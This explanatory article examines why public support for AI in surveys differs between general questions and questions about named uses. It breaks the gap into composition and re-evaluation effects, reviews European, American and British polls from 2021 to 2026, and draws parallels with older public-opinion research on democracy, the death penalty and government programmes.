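# Why stated public support for AI drops, or rises, when questions name specific uses

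## What the gap is and how it can arise

Public support for artificial intelligence (AI), as measured in surveys, depends on whether a question is about AI in general or a specific use. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 4,006 people in eight European countries, conducted in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. On a five-point scale from strong disapproval to strong approval, 63.4% approved of AI in general, but only 47.3% of the same people approved of its use in human resources (hiring and managing staff).

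A general question is about "AI" as a whole, while a named-use question is about one specific use, such as screening job applicants, reading medical scans or giving religious advice. The gap is the average support across the named uses minus the support in the general question, so it is negative when support drops and positive when support rises. Because the gap is based on an average, one unpopular use does not determine whether it is positive or negative. In the European survey, approval of AI in law enforcement and in environmental work averaged 67%, slightly above the general figure.

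In the United States, where general opinion of AI has become more negative, support is often higher for specific uses than for AI in general. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a study by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. Yet 74% wanted AI to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather. The difference between 74% and 10% doesn't measure the gap, because one question is about a feeling and the other is about a permitted role. Strictly, a gap can be measured only when both answers are on the same scale, and many of the contrasts that newspapers draw don't meet this condition.

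"General" is also a matter of degree. "AI in healthcare" is more specific than "AI", but it still covers many tasks. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 78% of US adults were open to AI translating for patients, while 46% wanted it to have no part in decisions on insurance claims. A question about "AI in healthcare" therefore combines uses that people view differently, as a question about "AI" does on a larger scale.

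### Splitting the gap in two

Anyone who answers a general question has to supply something to judge. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each respondent pictures one use on hearing "AI" and answers with that use in mind. Four quantities then describe each use:

- w, the share of people who picture it on hearing "AI"
- a, their approval of it at that moment
- v, the weight it has in the questionnaire's list of named uses
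- b, approval of it once a question names it

Support in the general question is the sum of w × a over all uses, and average support across the named uses is the sum of v × b. The gap is the difference between those sums. Adding and subtracting the sum of v × a splits it into two parts (Σ means "add up over all uses"):

gap = Σ(v − w)a + Σv(b − a)

The composition effect, Σ(v − w)a, arises because the uses on the questionnaire differ from the ones people had in mind. It can be large even if no opinion changes. The re-evaluation effect, Σv(b − a), arises when people judge the same use differently once a question names it.

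An invented example shows how large a gap the composition effect can produce on its own. A questionnaire names four uses, each with a weight of 0.25, and naming a use does not change the public's approval of it.

| Use | Approval | Weights (w) if people mostly picture writing help | Weights (w) if people mostly picture hiring and face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing help | 80% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
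| Reading scans | 70% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hiring | 40% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Face recognition | 30% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Support in the general question | | 69% | 43% |
| Average across the named uses | | 55% | 55% |
| Gap | | −14 points | +12 points |

The two publics agree about every use on the list, and nobody has changed their mind in either case. But a pollster who saw only the bottom row might conclude that naming specific uses makes one public less supportive of AI and the other more supportive.

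Now suppose that approval of AI in hiring falls from 40% to 20% when a question names that use, perhaps because people start to imagine a rejection letter that no human has read. The re-evaluation effect is then 0.25 × (−20), or −5 points, and the gaps become −19 and +7. In the +7 case, support still rises when questions name uses, even though the only change in people's judgments was lower approval of AI in hiring. So the sign of the gap does not show whether naming uses made people more or less favorable to them, or whether it changed their judgments at all.

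The weights v and w each add up to one, so if people approved of every use equally, the composition effect would be zero whichever uses they pictured. The researcher sets v by choosing which uses to list, so the size of any reported drop in support depends partly on that choice. Removing face recognition from the invented list raises the average across the remaining uses to about 63%, which changes the original gap of −14 points to −6 and the gap of +12 to +20.

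Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives a rough idea of w. Pew asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, and 29% mentioned chatbots, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. The detailed results, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), show 1% for medicine and healthcare, 1% for work and jobs, and less than half a percent for driverless cars. Neither hiring nor face recognition has its own category. Questionnaires that name specific uses routinely ask about these uses, so v and w plainly differ a great deal.

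Pew's shares are still only a proxy for w. A chatbot has many uses, so a person who thinks of ChatGPT may have homework or companionship in mind. People also picture the killer robot from films, but questionnaires about everyday uses leave it out, so in the formula it has a positive w and a v of zero. Some people picture no use at all, such as the 4% of Pew's respondents who gave a negative view of AI instead of naming a technology. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for a metaphor for AI and collected over 12,000 responses to study these looser images, which a list of uses cannot capture.

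The difference b − a may also not reflect a change of mind, because a covers only the people who pictured a use, while b covers everyone who answers the questionnaire. If keen users of chatbots are the ones who picture chatbots, approval will look lower when the question names chatbots, even though no one has changed their mind. To measure re-evaluation, a researcher has to find out what each person pictured and then ask the same person to judge that use by name.

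### Five explanations

Researchers and pollsters have proposed or assumed five explanations for why people answer general questions about AI differently from questions about specific uses. The explanations concern different parts of the formula, so each could explain part of the gap.

The question-wording explanation is that answers differ because the questions have different introductions, answer options or tone, even though they ask about the same thing (a framing effect). Wording mostly affects the re-evaluation term, where it makes a and b differ without any new judgment of the use. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compares five US surveys, shows how large such a difference can be. Pew offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited"; 37% chose it and 9% gave a positive answer. In a Quinnipiac University poll that asked about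 good and harm, 34% expected AI to do more good. The gap between general support and support for a named use would therefore differ by 25 points depending on which of these two figures was used for general support. (All five surveys leaned negative, so wording changed the level of measured support but not the overall balance of opinion.) Wording can also affect the composition term, because an example in the question may well become what people picture. Pew's 2021 version of its question, for instance, opened with a definition that mentioned recognising speech or pictures.

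One possible explanation is that the uses people picture when they hear "AI" differ from those a questionnaire lists. This difference is v − w in the composition term. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter Second Raven, describes a small study that fits this explanation. In October 2025, its researchers asked 500 US adults whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and an AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits. Among the 36% of respondents who had also considered society, 31% did. Weighting those figures by group size gives about 51%, close to the survey's overall result of 50%. If the group sizes were swapped, the total would fall to about 42%, even with opinion unchanged within each group. This assumes that people who start thinking about society would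 answer like those who already do, which the study cannot establish.

A Morning Consult poll comes closer to changing the picture itself. *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios article, reports that trust in AI rose from 41% to 55% after respondents read 65 favourable examples, among them a hospital system that cut sepsis deaths by about 20%. But the examples gave respondents new information as well as images. People who had never heard of the sepsis system may have come to think better of medical AI, which is a change in *a*, in addition to having it more in mind.

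According to the psychological distance explanation, "AI" in the abstract seems remote from a person's own life, and naming a use makes it seem closer, so people attend less to its purpose and more to its details. This explanation, drawn from construal-level theory in social psychology, concerns the re-evaluation term. It does not by itself determine whether support rises or drops, because the details may reassure or alarm people.

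On the fourth account, real differences between uses, people approve of some uses more than others, however the question is asked. These differences make *a* vary from one use to the next, which affects the composition term. The explanation from what people picture also depends on them, because if all uses were equally welcome, it would make no difference to the total which ones people pictured. There is little doubt that the differences exist. In a US survey that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews, support for risk-assessment technology ranged from over 80% for emergencies such as hurricanes to 36% for judging who might break immigration law. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) starts from the premise that acceptability varies dramatically between applications and looks for the reasons.

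Finally, the explanation from thinly formed opinion is that many people have no settled view of a given use and make up an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind. It chiefly concerns the re-evaluation term, since a and b are then unstable, although w may be just as unstable. The size of the gap depends on what comes to mind. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), on attitudes to military AI in nine countries, argues that people who know AI mainly from everyday life may extend their general view of it to the military case. If they do, b will be close to the general answer and the gap for unfamiliar uses will be small. If they respond instead to a vivid word in the question, the gap could be large and could disappear when the question is reworded. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that ordinary citizens' attitudes are less closely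 connected to one another than those of political elites. Someone with such loosely connected attitudes can approve of AI and object to most of its uses without noticing any conflict.

### Why developers have to choose a kind of question

One purpose of opinion research, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), is to give developers signals about how to shape their models' behaviour. Collecting people's values or judgments for this purpose is called value elicitation. For example, a company might ask a sample of the public whether its model should help an employer rank applicants, then train the model to fit the answer. Or it might ask what people want from AI in general and infer from that whether the model should help with ranking applicants.

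The two routes can lead to different models. In the invented public that mostly pictures writing help, general support is 69%, and a developer who took that as approval of face recognition would overestimate support for it by 39 points. Named-use questions avoid this error, but only for the uses they list. People also bring a chat model requests that no questionnaire covered, and for those the developer has to rely on something general, either a principle that people endorsed or an extrapolation from the uses they judged.

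How a developer should use these answers depends on which part of the formula produces the gap. If the gap comes entirely from composition, the general and named-use answers do not conflict, and the named-use answers give the same opinions in more detail. If people re-evaluate a use when a question names it, the developer has two different judgments of that use from the same person and must decide which to follow. If people have barely formed an opinion, it may be better to let them learn more before counting their answers. Deliberative polls are designed for this. Researchers survey a random sample, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it in small groups, and then ask them the same questions again.

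## What surveys show about AI in general and about named uses

In many surveys, the same people answer a general question about AI and several about named uses, but few surveys use the same answer scale for both. Support sometimes drops and sometimes rises when questions name specific uses, according to European and American polls from 2021 to 2026. In several of these polls, the direction depends on which general question the pollster chose and which uses the pollster listed.

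### A drop in Europe in 2021

The clearest drop is in the eight-country survey by Scantamburlo and colleagues. Respondents read a short definition of AI, rated AI in general, and later rated its use in ten sectors on the same scale, so the ratings can be compared directly. While 63.4% approved of AI in general, 47.3% approved of its use in human resources, a drop of 16 points. Only 21.2% disapproved of AI in human resources and nearly a third took the middle position, so the low approval may reflect hesitation as much as opposition.

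But human resources was the least popular of the ten sectors. Law enforcement and the environment were the most popular, at about 67% on average, followed by manufacturing, healthcare and agriculture. The other seven sectors all lie between 47.3% and about 67%, so the average across the ten must be between 51% and 65%. That puts the gap between −12 and +2 points. Those bounds make a drop more likely than a rise, but the drop could be much smaller than the hiring figure suggests, or there may be no drop at all.

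The survey also described two specific systems. 44.7% of respondents said they would be fairly or very comfortable with one that screens applicants' CVs and selects who to interview, and 58.3% were comfortable with a smart meter that uses AI to recommend more efficient energy use and passes on personalised offers from suppliers. Both figures are lower than approval of AI in the nearest sector, by about 3 points for CV screening and 9 for the meter. But the question had also changed from approval to comfort, and people can approve of something that makes them uncomfortable, as many do of surgery, so these gaps don't establish that support keeps falling as descriptions get more detailed.

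Differences between countries were larger than the drop for human resources. Almost 80% of Romanians and Spaniards approved of AI in general, against fewer than half of the French. In Poland, about 67% were comfortable with CV screening, and about the same share were comfortable with a smart meter. Across the survey, 49.5% of respondents said they knew little or nothing about AI. Only about half thought AI had much of a presence in human resources, the lowest share for any sector, so many were rating a use they did not believe was common.

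### An apparent rise in the United States in 2025

Kennedy and colleagues asked 5,023 US adults in June 2025 about ten roles that AI might play. Most accepted at least a small role for AI in weather forecasting (74%), searching for financial crimes (70%), searching for fraud in benefit claims (70%), developing new medicines (66%) and identifying crime suspects (61%). Fewer than half accepted one in mental health support (46%), jury selection (33%) or decisions about how to govern the country (27%). Fewer than one in five accepted any role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 11% accepted one in advising people about their faith in God.

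Support for every role on the list looks like a rise when compared with the 10% who were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. Even religious advice appears to gain support, although 73% of respondents wanted AI to have no part in it, so the comparison is flawed.

One problem is that "at least a small role" is a lenient test. Someone who would let a forecaster glance at an AI model's output counts the same as someone who would let AI produce the whole forecast. For weather forecasting, 35% wanted AI to have a big role and 39% a small one, while only 11% wanted it to have a big role in mental health support. Averaged over the ten roles, acceptance is about 48% if a small role counts and about 18% if only a big role does.

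The excitement question is a strict test of support, because 38% chose the middle answer, saying they were equally concerned and excited. A person can feel that way and still want AI in most of the ten roles.

Kennedy and colleagues asked another general question in the survey, whether people would let AI assist them with day-to-day tasks. The answers give a very different comparison, with 73% saying at least a little, including 13% who said a lot.

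| General measure | Result | Average over the ten roles | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 48% (at least a small role) | +38 points |
| Would let AI assist at least a little | 73% | 48% (at least a small role) | −25 points |
| Would let AI assist a lot | 13% | 18% (a big role) | +5 points |

None of these rows properly measures the gap. The top row compares how people feel about AI with what they would allow it to do. The other two compare AI's role in society with its help on the respondent's own tasks, which is a different subject and one where the respondent has control. But the lower two rows do pair answers of similar strength, and their results point in opposite directions. The well-known American "rise" in this survey is based on the top row.

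Americans have become more negative about AI in general. The share more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed close to that level, while the share more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2025. So American support seems to rise when questions name specific uses, but it rises from a low level that is fairly recent.

People with more education were more likely to accept AI in the popular roles, but education made hardly any difference to views on matchmaking. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 85% accepted AI in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those with a high school diploma or less. Majorities at every level of education wanted AI to have no role in matchmaking.

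### One scale for both questions, in 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids the problem of different scales by asking whether AI would do more good than harm in respondents' day-to-day lives, in education and in health care. Its interviewers telephoned 1,397 US adults in March 2026.

| | More good than harm | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Day-to-day life | 34% | 55% |
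| Education | 27% | 64% |
| Health care | 43% | 45% |

The average for education and health care is 35%, 1 point above the figure for "day-to-day life" and well within the poll's margin of error. That average combines a 7-point drop for education with a 9-point rise for health care, so a poll that named only one of them would have shown a clear drop or a clear rise, depending on which it named. The comparison covers only two broad areas, and "day-to-day life" is itself a little narrower than AI as a whole. Still, it is the cleanest recent American comparison, and it shows neither a general drop nor a general rise.

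Quinnipiac's polling also bears on the idea that opinion of AI in general has soured while opinion of particular uses has held up. That would turn a drop in support into a rise even if nobody reacted to a use being named. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to do more good than harm fell by 4 points for day-to-day life and by 5 points for education. Quinnipiac had no earlier figure for health care.

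The poll used different scales for questions about other uses. On military uses, 36% supported AI selecting targets and 45% supported AI surveillance for security purposes. Only 15% would take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedule. If an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 3% would want to rely on the tool alone, 14% on a human alone and 81% on both.

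As the scan question suggests, a phrase such as "AI in health care" leaves open how much the AI decides. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026, which asked how much AI should be involved in five decisions: who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would leave it to AI with no human supervision, while 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved. Some would let AI assist but not decide, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

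Put the assisting and deciding groups together and fewer than 44% accepted any AI in hiring, and fewer than 36% in parole. In the same survey 46% had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Confidence and permission are again unlike scales, but to the extent that the comparison can be made, it leans towards a drop, in the same country where weather forecasting and medicines had produced a rise a year earlier. All five decisions that Rutgers named are ones in which a person could be refused something important. (The sample was a nonprobability one, recruited online to match quotas, so its percentages are less secure than those of Pew or Quinnipiac.)

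### Benefit and concern asked separately in Britain

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents, which the institute conducted with The Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. For each of eight uses of AI, respondents rated how beneficial they thought it was and, separately, how concerned they were about it. Separate ratings distinguish people who see a lot of both good and bad in a use from people with no view, who would look the same on a single scale from good to bad.

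The last column below is calculated from those results. If 91% of the public call a use beneficial and 39% are concerned about it, at least 30% must hold both views.

| Use | Beneficial | Concerned | Smallest possible share who feel both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% | 30% |
| General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT | 63% | 47% | 10% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% | 13% |
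| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% | 59% | 6% |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% | 20% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% | 0% |

The other two uses were assessing cancer risk from a scan, which 86% thought beneficial, and assessing whether someone will repay a loan. The researchers also subtracted each person's concern rating for a use from their benefit rating. The public's average score was positive for cancer scans (1.34), facial recognition (1.17), general-purpose chatbots (0.38) and loans. It was negative for robotic care assistants (−0.07), mental health chatbots (−0.56), welfare assessments and driverless cars. Cancer scans scored higher than facial recognition even though fewer people called them beneficial, so the ranking of uses depends on whether the measure includes concern.

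The institute deliberately did not ask for an overall rating of AI, objecting that most research treats AI as a single thing, so we can't calculate a gap between general support and support for named uses. The nearest general result is that 63% were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives, while 91% saw a benefit in police facial recognition. These results can both hold because the first concerns comfort with decisions about oneself, and most people probably expect police facial recognition to identify someone else.

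Views on specific uses of AI differ between groups. Police facial recognition concerned 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public. The same two groups were more positive than average about general-purpose chatbots, which 80% of each thought beneficial. Their views of AI depended on the use, and a national average for either use hides how they differ from the wider public. The figure for Black respondents is approximate because it is based on 198 people.

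Six of the eight uses had appeared in an earlier wave in 2022/23. Since then, perceived benefit has barely changed, but concern has risen for all six, including from 44% to 59% for welfare assessments. Opinion can therefore appear stable or more negative depending on whether a survey asks about benefits or concerns. The institute warns that the two samples differ, because the later one added Northern Ireland and more people from minority and low-income groups, though weighting corrects for some of this.

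Even within a named use such as general-purpose chatbots, the public's willingness varies by task. About 67% of the public had used chatbots, or were open to using them, to search for answers and recommendations. For help with a job application, 53% had used them or were open to it, and 39% did not want to use them at all.

### General opinion in the autumn of 2026

Recent American polls on AI in general are mostly negative, though their questions differ. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults in late September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A poll reported the same month in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it, and were hopeful about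 scientific advances but worried about jobs. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a similar mix of hope and worry.

A view about the pace of AI development is compatible with almost any view about its uses. Someone can think that companies are moving too fast and still want AI used in cancer screening right away. The 64% should therefore not be read as opposition to AI, and it would be a poor general figure for calculating the gap.

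Surveys differ on whether opinion of AI is still getting worse. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the September successor to the March poll, 34% again expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 53% expected more harm. In the yearly survey that Gallup (2026) runs with Bentley University, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, which nearly returned it to the 40% recorded in 2023. Gallup's question also has a middle answer, equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose.

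Democrats and Republicans have diverged on AI more clearly than overall opinion has changed. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI highly risky for society in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults. In September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The questions differ, but Rutgers found a similar divergence when it asked the same question twice. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence hardly changed. National figures can therefore stay flat while the parties move in opposite directions, and answers to general questions about AI may now reflect people's party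 as well as their view of the technology.

Eom and colleagues also asked the same questions about generative AI, which produces text and images. This is a narrower category than AI but still not a specific use. Fewer people thought generative AI highly risky for society (40.3%, against 48.6% for AI as a whole), and fewer thought it highly beneficial (21.7% against 25.5%). Narrowing the subject seems to have weakened both judgments. The public would therefore have seemed more favourable to generative AI than to AI as a whole if asked only about risk, and less favourable if asked only about benefit. The published tables label the top answers slightly differently for the two subjects, which may account for some of the difference.

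### Stated concern and actual use

Use of AI grew quickly while general opinion of it worsened. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share expecting more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%. In the Rutgers series, use of at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

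For a few reasons, these figures on people's behaviour are not enough to show that their negative answers about AI in general are insincere.

In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. Daily users were about as likely to be worried about AI as adults overall (48% against 50%). Only 21% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, yet more than twice as many used AI for research. People who don't trust AI can still use it by checking its answers or asking about things that don't matter much.

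People also mostly use AI for purposes that pollsters don't name. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 42% of US adults use chatbots to search for information, 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work and 25% of all adults use them for fun or entertainment. In hiring, lending and parole, an organisation uses the system, and survey respondents imagine it being used on them. Katherine Ognyanova, who coauthored the Rutgers report, distinguishes using a tool from "trusting it fully".

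Results for personal use and named-use questions agree more closely when the questions cover similar tasks. Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 20% had used AI for medical advice, 15% for personal advice and 5% for companionship, all far below the share who had used it for research. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 40% had used general-purpose chatbots for at least one task, while 33% had used them at least a few times to search for answers and 8% for guidance on matters such as legal disputes or tax. In Labow's report, 21% of Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, but only 10% to decide whom to vote for. These declines resemble the fall in acceptance from weather forecasting to matchmaking, but they are weaker evidence about approval because use also depends on whether the occasion arises, and many people have no legal dispute to ask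 about.

People can also worry about AI's effect on society while seeing less risk for themselves. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 48.6% thought AI highly risky for society, but only 24.1% thought it highly risky for themselves. Quinnipiac found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. It is therefore consistent to fear for the labour market and still use a chatbot to edit an email.

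People who have never used AI seem more negative about it, at least on some questions. In a March 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 62% of those who had seen it used but had never used it themselves. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. The Rutgers series is some evidence against reassurance as the main explanation, because the share of people using AI rose by 22 points while overall confidence stayed at about 46%.

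### The surveys side by side

The table lists the surveys that have both a general result and results for named uses. For the Rutgers survey, it shows hiring and parole, the two decisions for which the university reported how many people would accept AI as an assistant.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | General result | Highest named use | Lowest named use | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
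| Scantamburlo and colleagues | June 2021 | 4,006 adults, eight European countries | 63.4% approve of AI | Law enforcement and environment, about 67% | Human resources, 47.3% | Probably a drop: between −12 and +2 points over ten sectors |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | October–November 2024 | 3,513 UK adults | 63% uncomfortable with AI decisions about their lives | Police facial recognition, 91% see a benefit | Mental health chatbots, 36% see a benefit | None computable: no general rating of benefit |
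| Kennedy and colleagues | June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | 10% more excited than concerned; 73% would accept some help from AI | Weather forecasting, 74% accept a role | Advice about faith in God, 11% accept a role | Rise against excitement, drop against willingness; unlike scales |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026 | 1,397 US adults | 34% expect more good than harm | Health care, 43% | Education, 27% | About zero (+1 point), same scale |
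| Rutgers | July–August 2026 | 5,154 US adults | 46% confident that AI will act in the public interest | Hiring, 34% would let AI assist | Parole, 26% would let AI assist | Leans towards a drop; unlike scales |

Where the uses cover a wide range, support for the best-liked and least-liked uses differs widely, by up to 63 points in the Pew survey. In every row, the gap between support for AI in general and support for named uses is small, uncertain or impossible to compute. Only the European survey and Quinnipiac's used one scale throughout. The rows differ in country, year, scale and list of uses, and any of these differences could change the sign of the gap, so the last column does not show that naming uses once lowered support and now raises it.

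These surveys also can't separate the composition effect from the re-evaluation effect, because none recorded what people pictured when they answered the general question. Quinnipiac's +1 could have arisen without naming health care and education changing people's views of AI in those areas. It could also have arisen if people thought worse of both uses once the interviewer named them, but had pictured something they liked even less, such as killer robots, when answering the general question.

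Question order may also have affected the results. Scantamburlo and colleagues asked the general question near the start, before those about sectors and scenarios, and earlier answers can influence later ones as people try to be consistent or look for a contrast. Because everyone got the same order, nobody can tell how much of the 16-point drop for human resources would have remained if the order had been different.

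The percentages also combine firm opinions with answers improvised on the spot. On each of the ten roles in the Pew survey, between 13% and 19% said they were not sure. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 19% did not know whether the benefits of AI for society outweighed the drawbacks. Others who were just as unsure will have picked an answer because the questionnaire offered one. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would reveal some of these improvised answers, and randomly varying the wording or the order would show how easily answers change.

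## The same gap in opinion on rights, spending and wind farms

Political scientists were comparing general and specific answers decades before pollsters asked about AI, and they found gaps in both directions. Americans agreed less about free speech, and were less supportive of the death penalty, when a question described a specific case. But they supported particular government programmes while rejecting big government in general. Few of these studies fit the strict definition of the gap better than the AI surveys do, but they cover opinions that people had held for years, which helps to show whether the gap depends on the subject being new.

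### Agreement on democracy, disagreement on Communists

Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested a common claim among political theorists that a democracy needs near-universal agreement on its basic principles. They drew random samples of 1% of the registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Interviewers read out five abstract statements, such as that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions, and ten concrete ones that applied the same principles to specific cases.

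Between 94.7% and 98.0% of voters agreed with the abstract statements. Agreement did not reach 90% on any of the ten concrete statements in either town. Most voters in both towns would have kept a legally elected Communist mayor out of office, and most wanted only taxpayers to vote in referendums on tax-funded projects. A majority gave the undemocratic answer to four of the ten statements in Ann Arbor and to six in Tallahassee. Highly educated voters were more likely to give democratic answers, but 75.8% of those in Ann Arbor still wanted to restrict the referendums to taxpayers.

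Prothro and Grigg inferred that people who endorsed free speech in general but would refuse a Communist a platform were reacting to Communism, not to free speech. Similarly, a respondent who objects to AI in parole decisions may be thinking mostly about prisons, and one who accepts it in weather forecasting may just like accurate forecasts. Their answers would then combine a view of AI with a view of the field, and a survey would need a matching question about the same decision without AI to separate the two.

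The comparison with AI is poor in other ways. Denying some citizens a vote contradicts the statement that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, but someone can approve of AI in general without approving of every use.

There is also a simple problem of arithmetic. Agreement that starts at 95% can rise by at most 5 points, while it can fall by 95. Few Americans in the 1950s would have told an interviewer that they opposed democracy, and people are under no comparable pressure to speak well of AI. The 63.4% of Europeans who approved of AI in 2021 left room for movement either way, and the low American figures of 2025 and 2026 leave far more room for a rise than for a drop. (The study has also had critics. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, disputed both its theory and its evidence.)

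### The death penalty in general and in particular cases

The gaps are large even on the death penalty, where Americans took sides long ago. This suggests that weak or improvised opinions are not the only cause.

Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 residents of Northern California, of whom 58.8% favoured the death penalty and 30.8% opposed it. Yet a majority did not want to execute everyone convicted of any particular crime. This result overstates the drop in support, because it excludes supporters who want juries to decide case by case.

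Later polls asked about individual circumstances. *American Public Opinion on the Death Penalty* (Gross, 1998), which updates an earlier review by Gross and Ellsworth, collects many of them.

| What the question described | Support for the death penalty |
|---|---|
| Murder, with no details (1982–1996) | 70–76% |
| Murder, with life without parole as the stated alternative | 50–61% |
| A killer under the influence of drugs or alcohol | 55–63% |
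| A killer severely abused as a child | 47–48% |
| An accomplice to the killing | 25–29% |
| A killer with an intellectual disability | 9% |

Hearing arguments barely changed people's general support for the death penalty. In a 1994 poll by the University of California at Berkeley, interviewers gave randomly chosen respondents an argument for the death penalty, an argument against it, both or neither, and support stayed between 78% and 82%. Gross compares a position on the death penalty to being a Republican or a Red Sox fan. So people can hold a general opinion firmly, as part of who they are, and still abandon it in many of the cases it covers.

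In the second row of the table, support for the death penalty fell by 15 to 20 points when pollsters merely stated the alternative to execution. This matters for AI surveys because questions about AI in hiring or lending often leave the alternative unstated, so one respondent may compare the system with a fair-minded recruiter and another with a manager who hires friends.

The 9% in the last row comes from a question that was ninth in a series about mitigating circumstances. When an earlier poll asked about defendants with an intellectual disability in a separate question, 32% accepted a death sentence. Gross attributes the difference to contrast with the preceding items in the series. The same effect could occur when a poll lists AI uses.

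Support for the death penalty also usually fell when a question named a notorious defendant. In one survey 70% favoured it in general but only 55% favoured it for O.J. Simpson if he was convicted. In another, 74% favoured it in general and 68% for Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, was the exception, so naming a case could raise support if the case was bad enough. Across three surveys that asked both questions, support averaged 72% for executing him and 69% for the death penalty in general.

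A Canadian study shows that whether support rises or drops can depend on how researchers count it. For *Public Attitudes Towards the Death Penalty*, Mills and Zamble (1998) stopped 372 passers-by on a city pavement in Ontario, asked for their general view and then had them choose sentences in 12 homicide cases. More people chose death in at least one case than favoured the death penalty in general, which looks like a rise. But a majority chose it only for the most heinous murder, which looks like a drop in almost all the other cases.

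Both results are correct. The share who choose death at least once can't fall as researchers add cases, but the average over the cases can rise or fall. In a poll on AI, the share who accept at least one use likewise couldn't fall as the poll added uses.

### Conservatives who like government programmes

The best-known example of support rising when questions name specific programmes comes from Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril's 1967 book, which analysed Gallup surveys from 1964. In *Political Beliefs and Public Opinion*, Free (1971) described a majority as ideologically conservative but operationally liberal. These people disliked the idea of big government but supported vast welfare programmes in practice.

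*The Political Beliefs of Americans*, Mayday Bookstore's 2017 blog post about the book, gives an example of each kind of question. 75% agreed with the operational statement that the federal government was responsible for reducing unemployment, and 76% agreed with the ideological statement that anybody fit and willing to work can get a job and support themselves. If the same people answered both questions, at least 51% must have agreed with both.

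Those answers are in tension but don't contradict each other, because someone can believe that work is there for anyone who looks and still want the government to act in a recession. The two questions don't measure support for government in general and for one of its programmes on the same scale, so they can't be used to calculate a gap. But they do show that the same public can sound conservative or liberal depending on which question a pollster picks.

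Ellis and Stimson (2009), in *Symbolic ideology in the American electorate*, still found Americans combining conservative symbols with liberal policy preferences. In a later book, they studied these "conflicted conservatives." One explanation they consider is that people pick up the label "conservative" from outside politics. Someone who thinks of their religion or family life as conservative may also tell a pollster they are conservative without thinking about government budgets.

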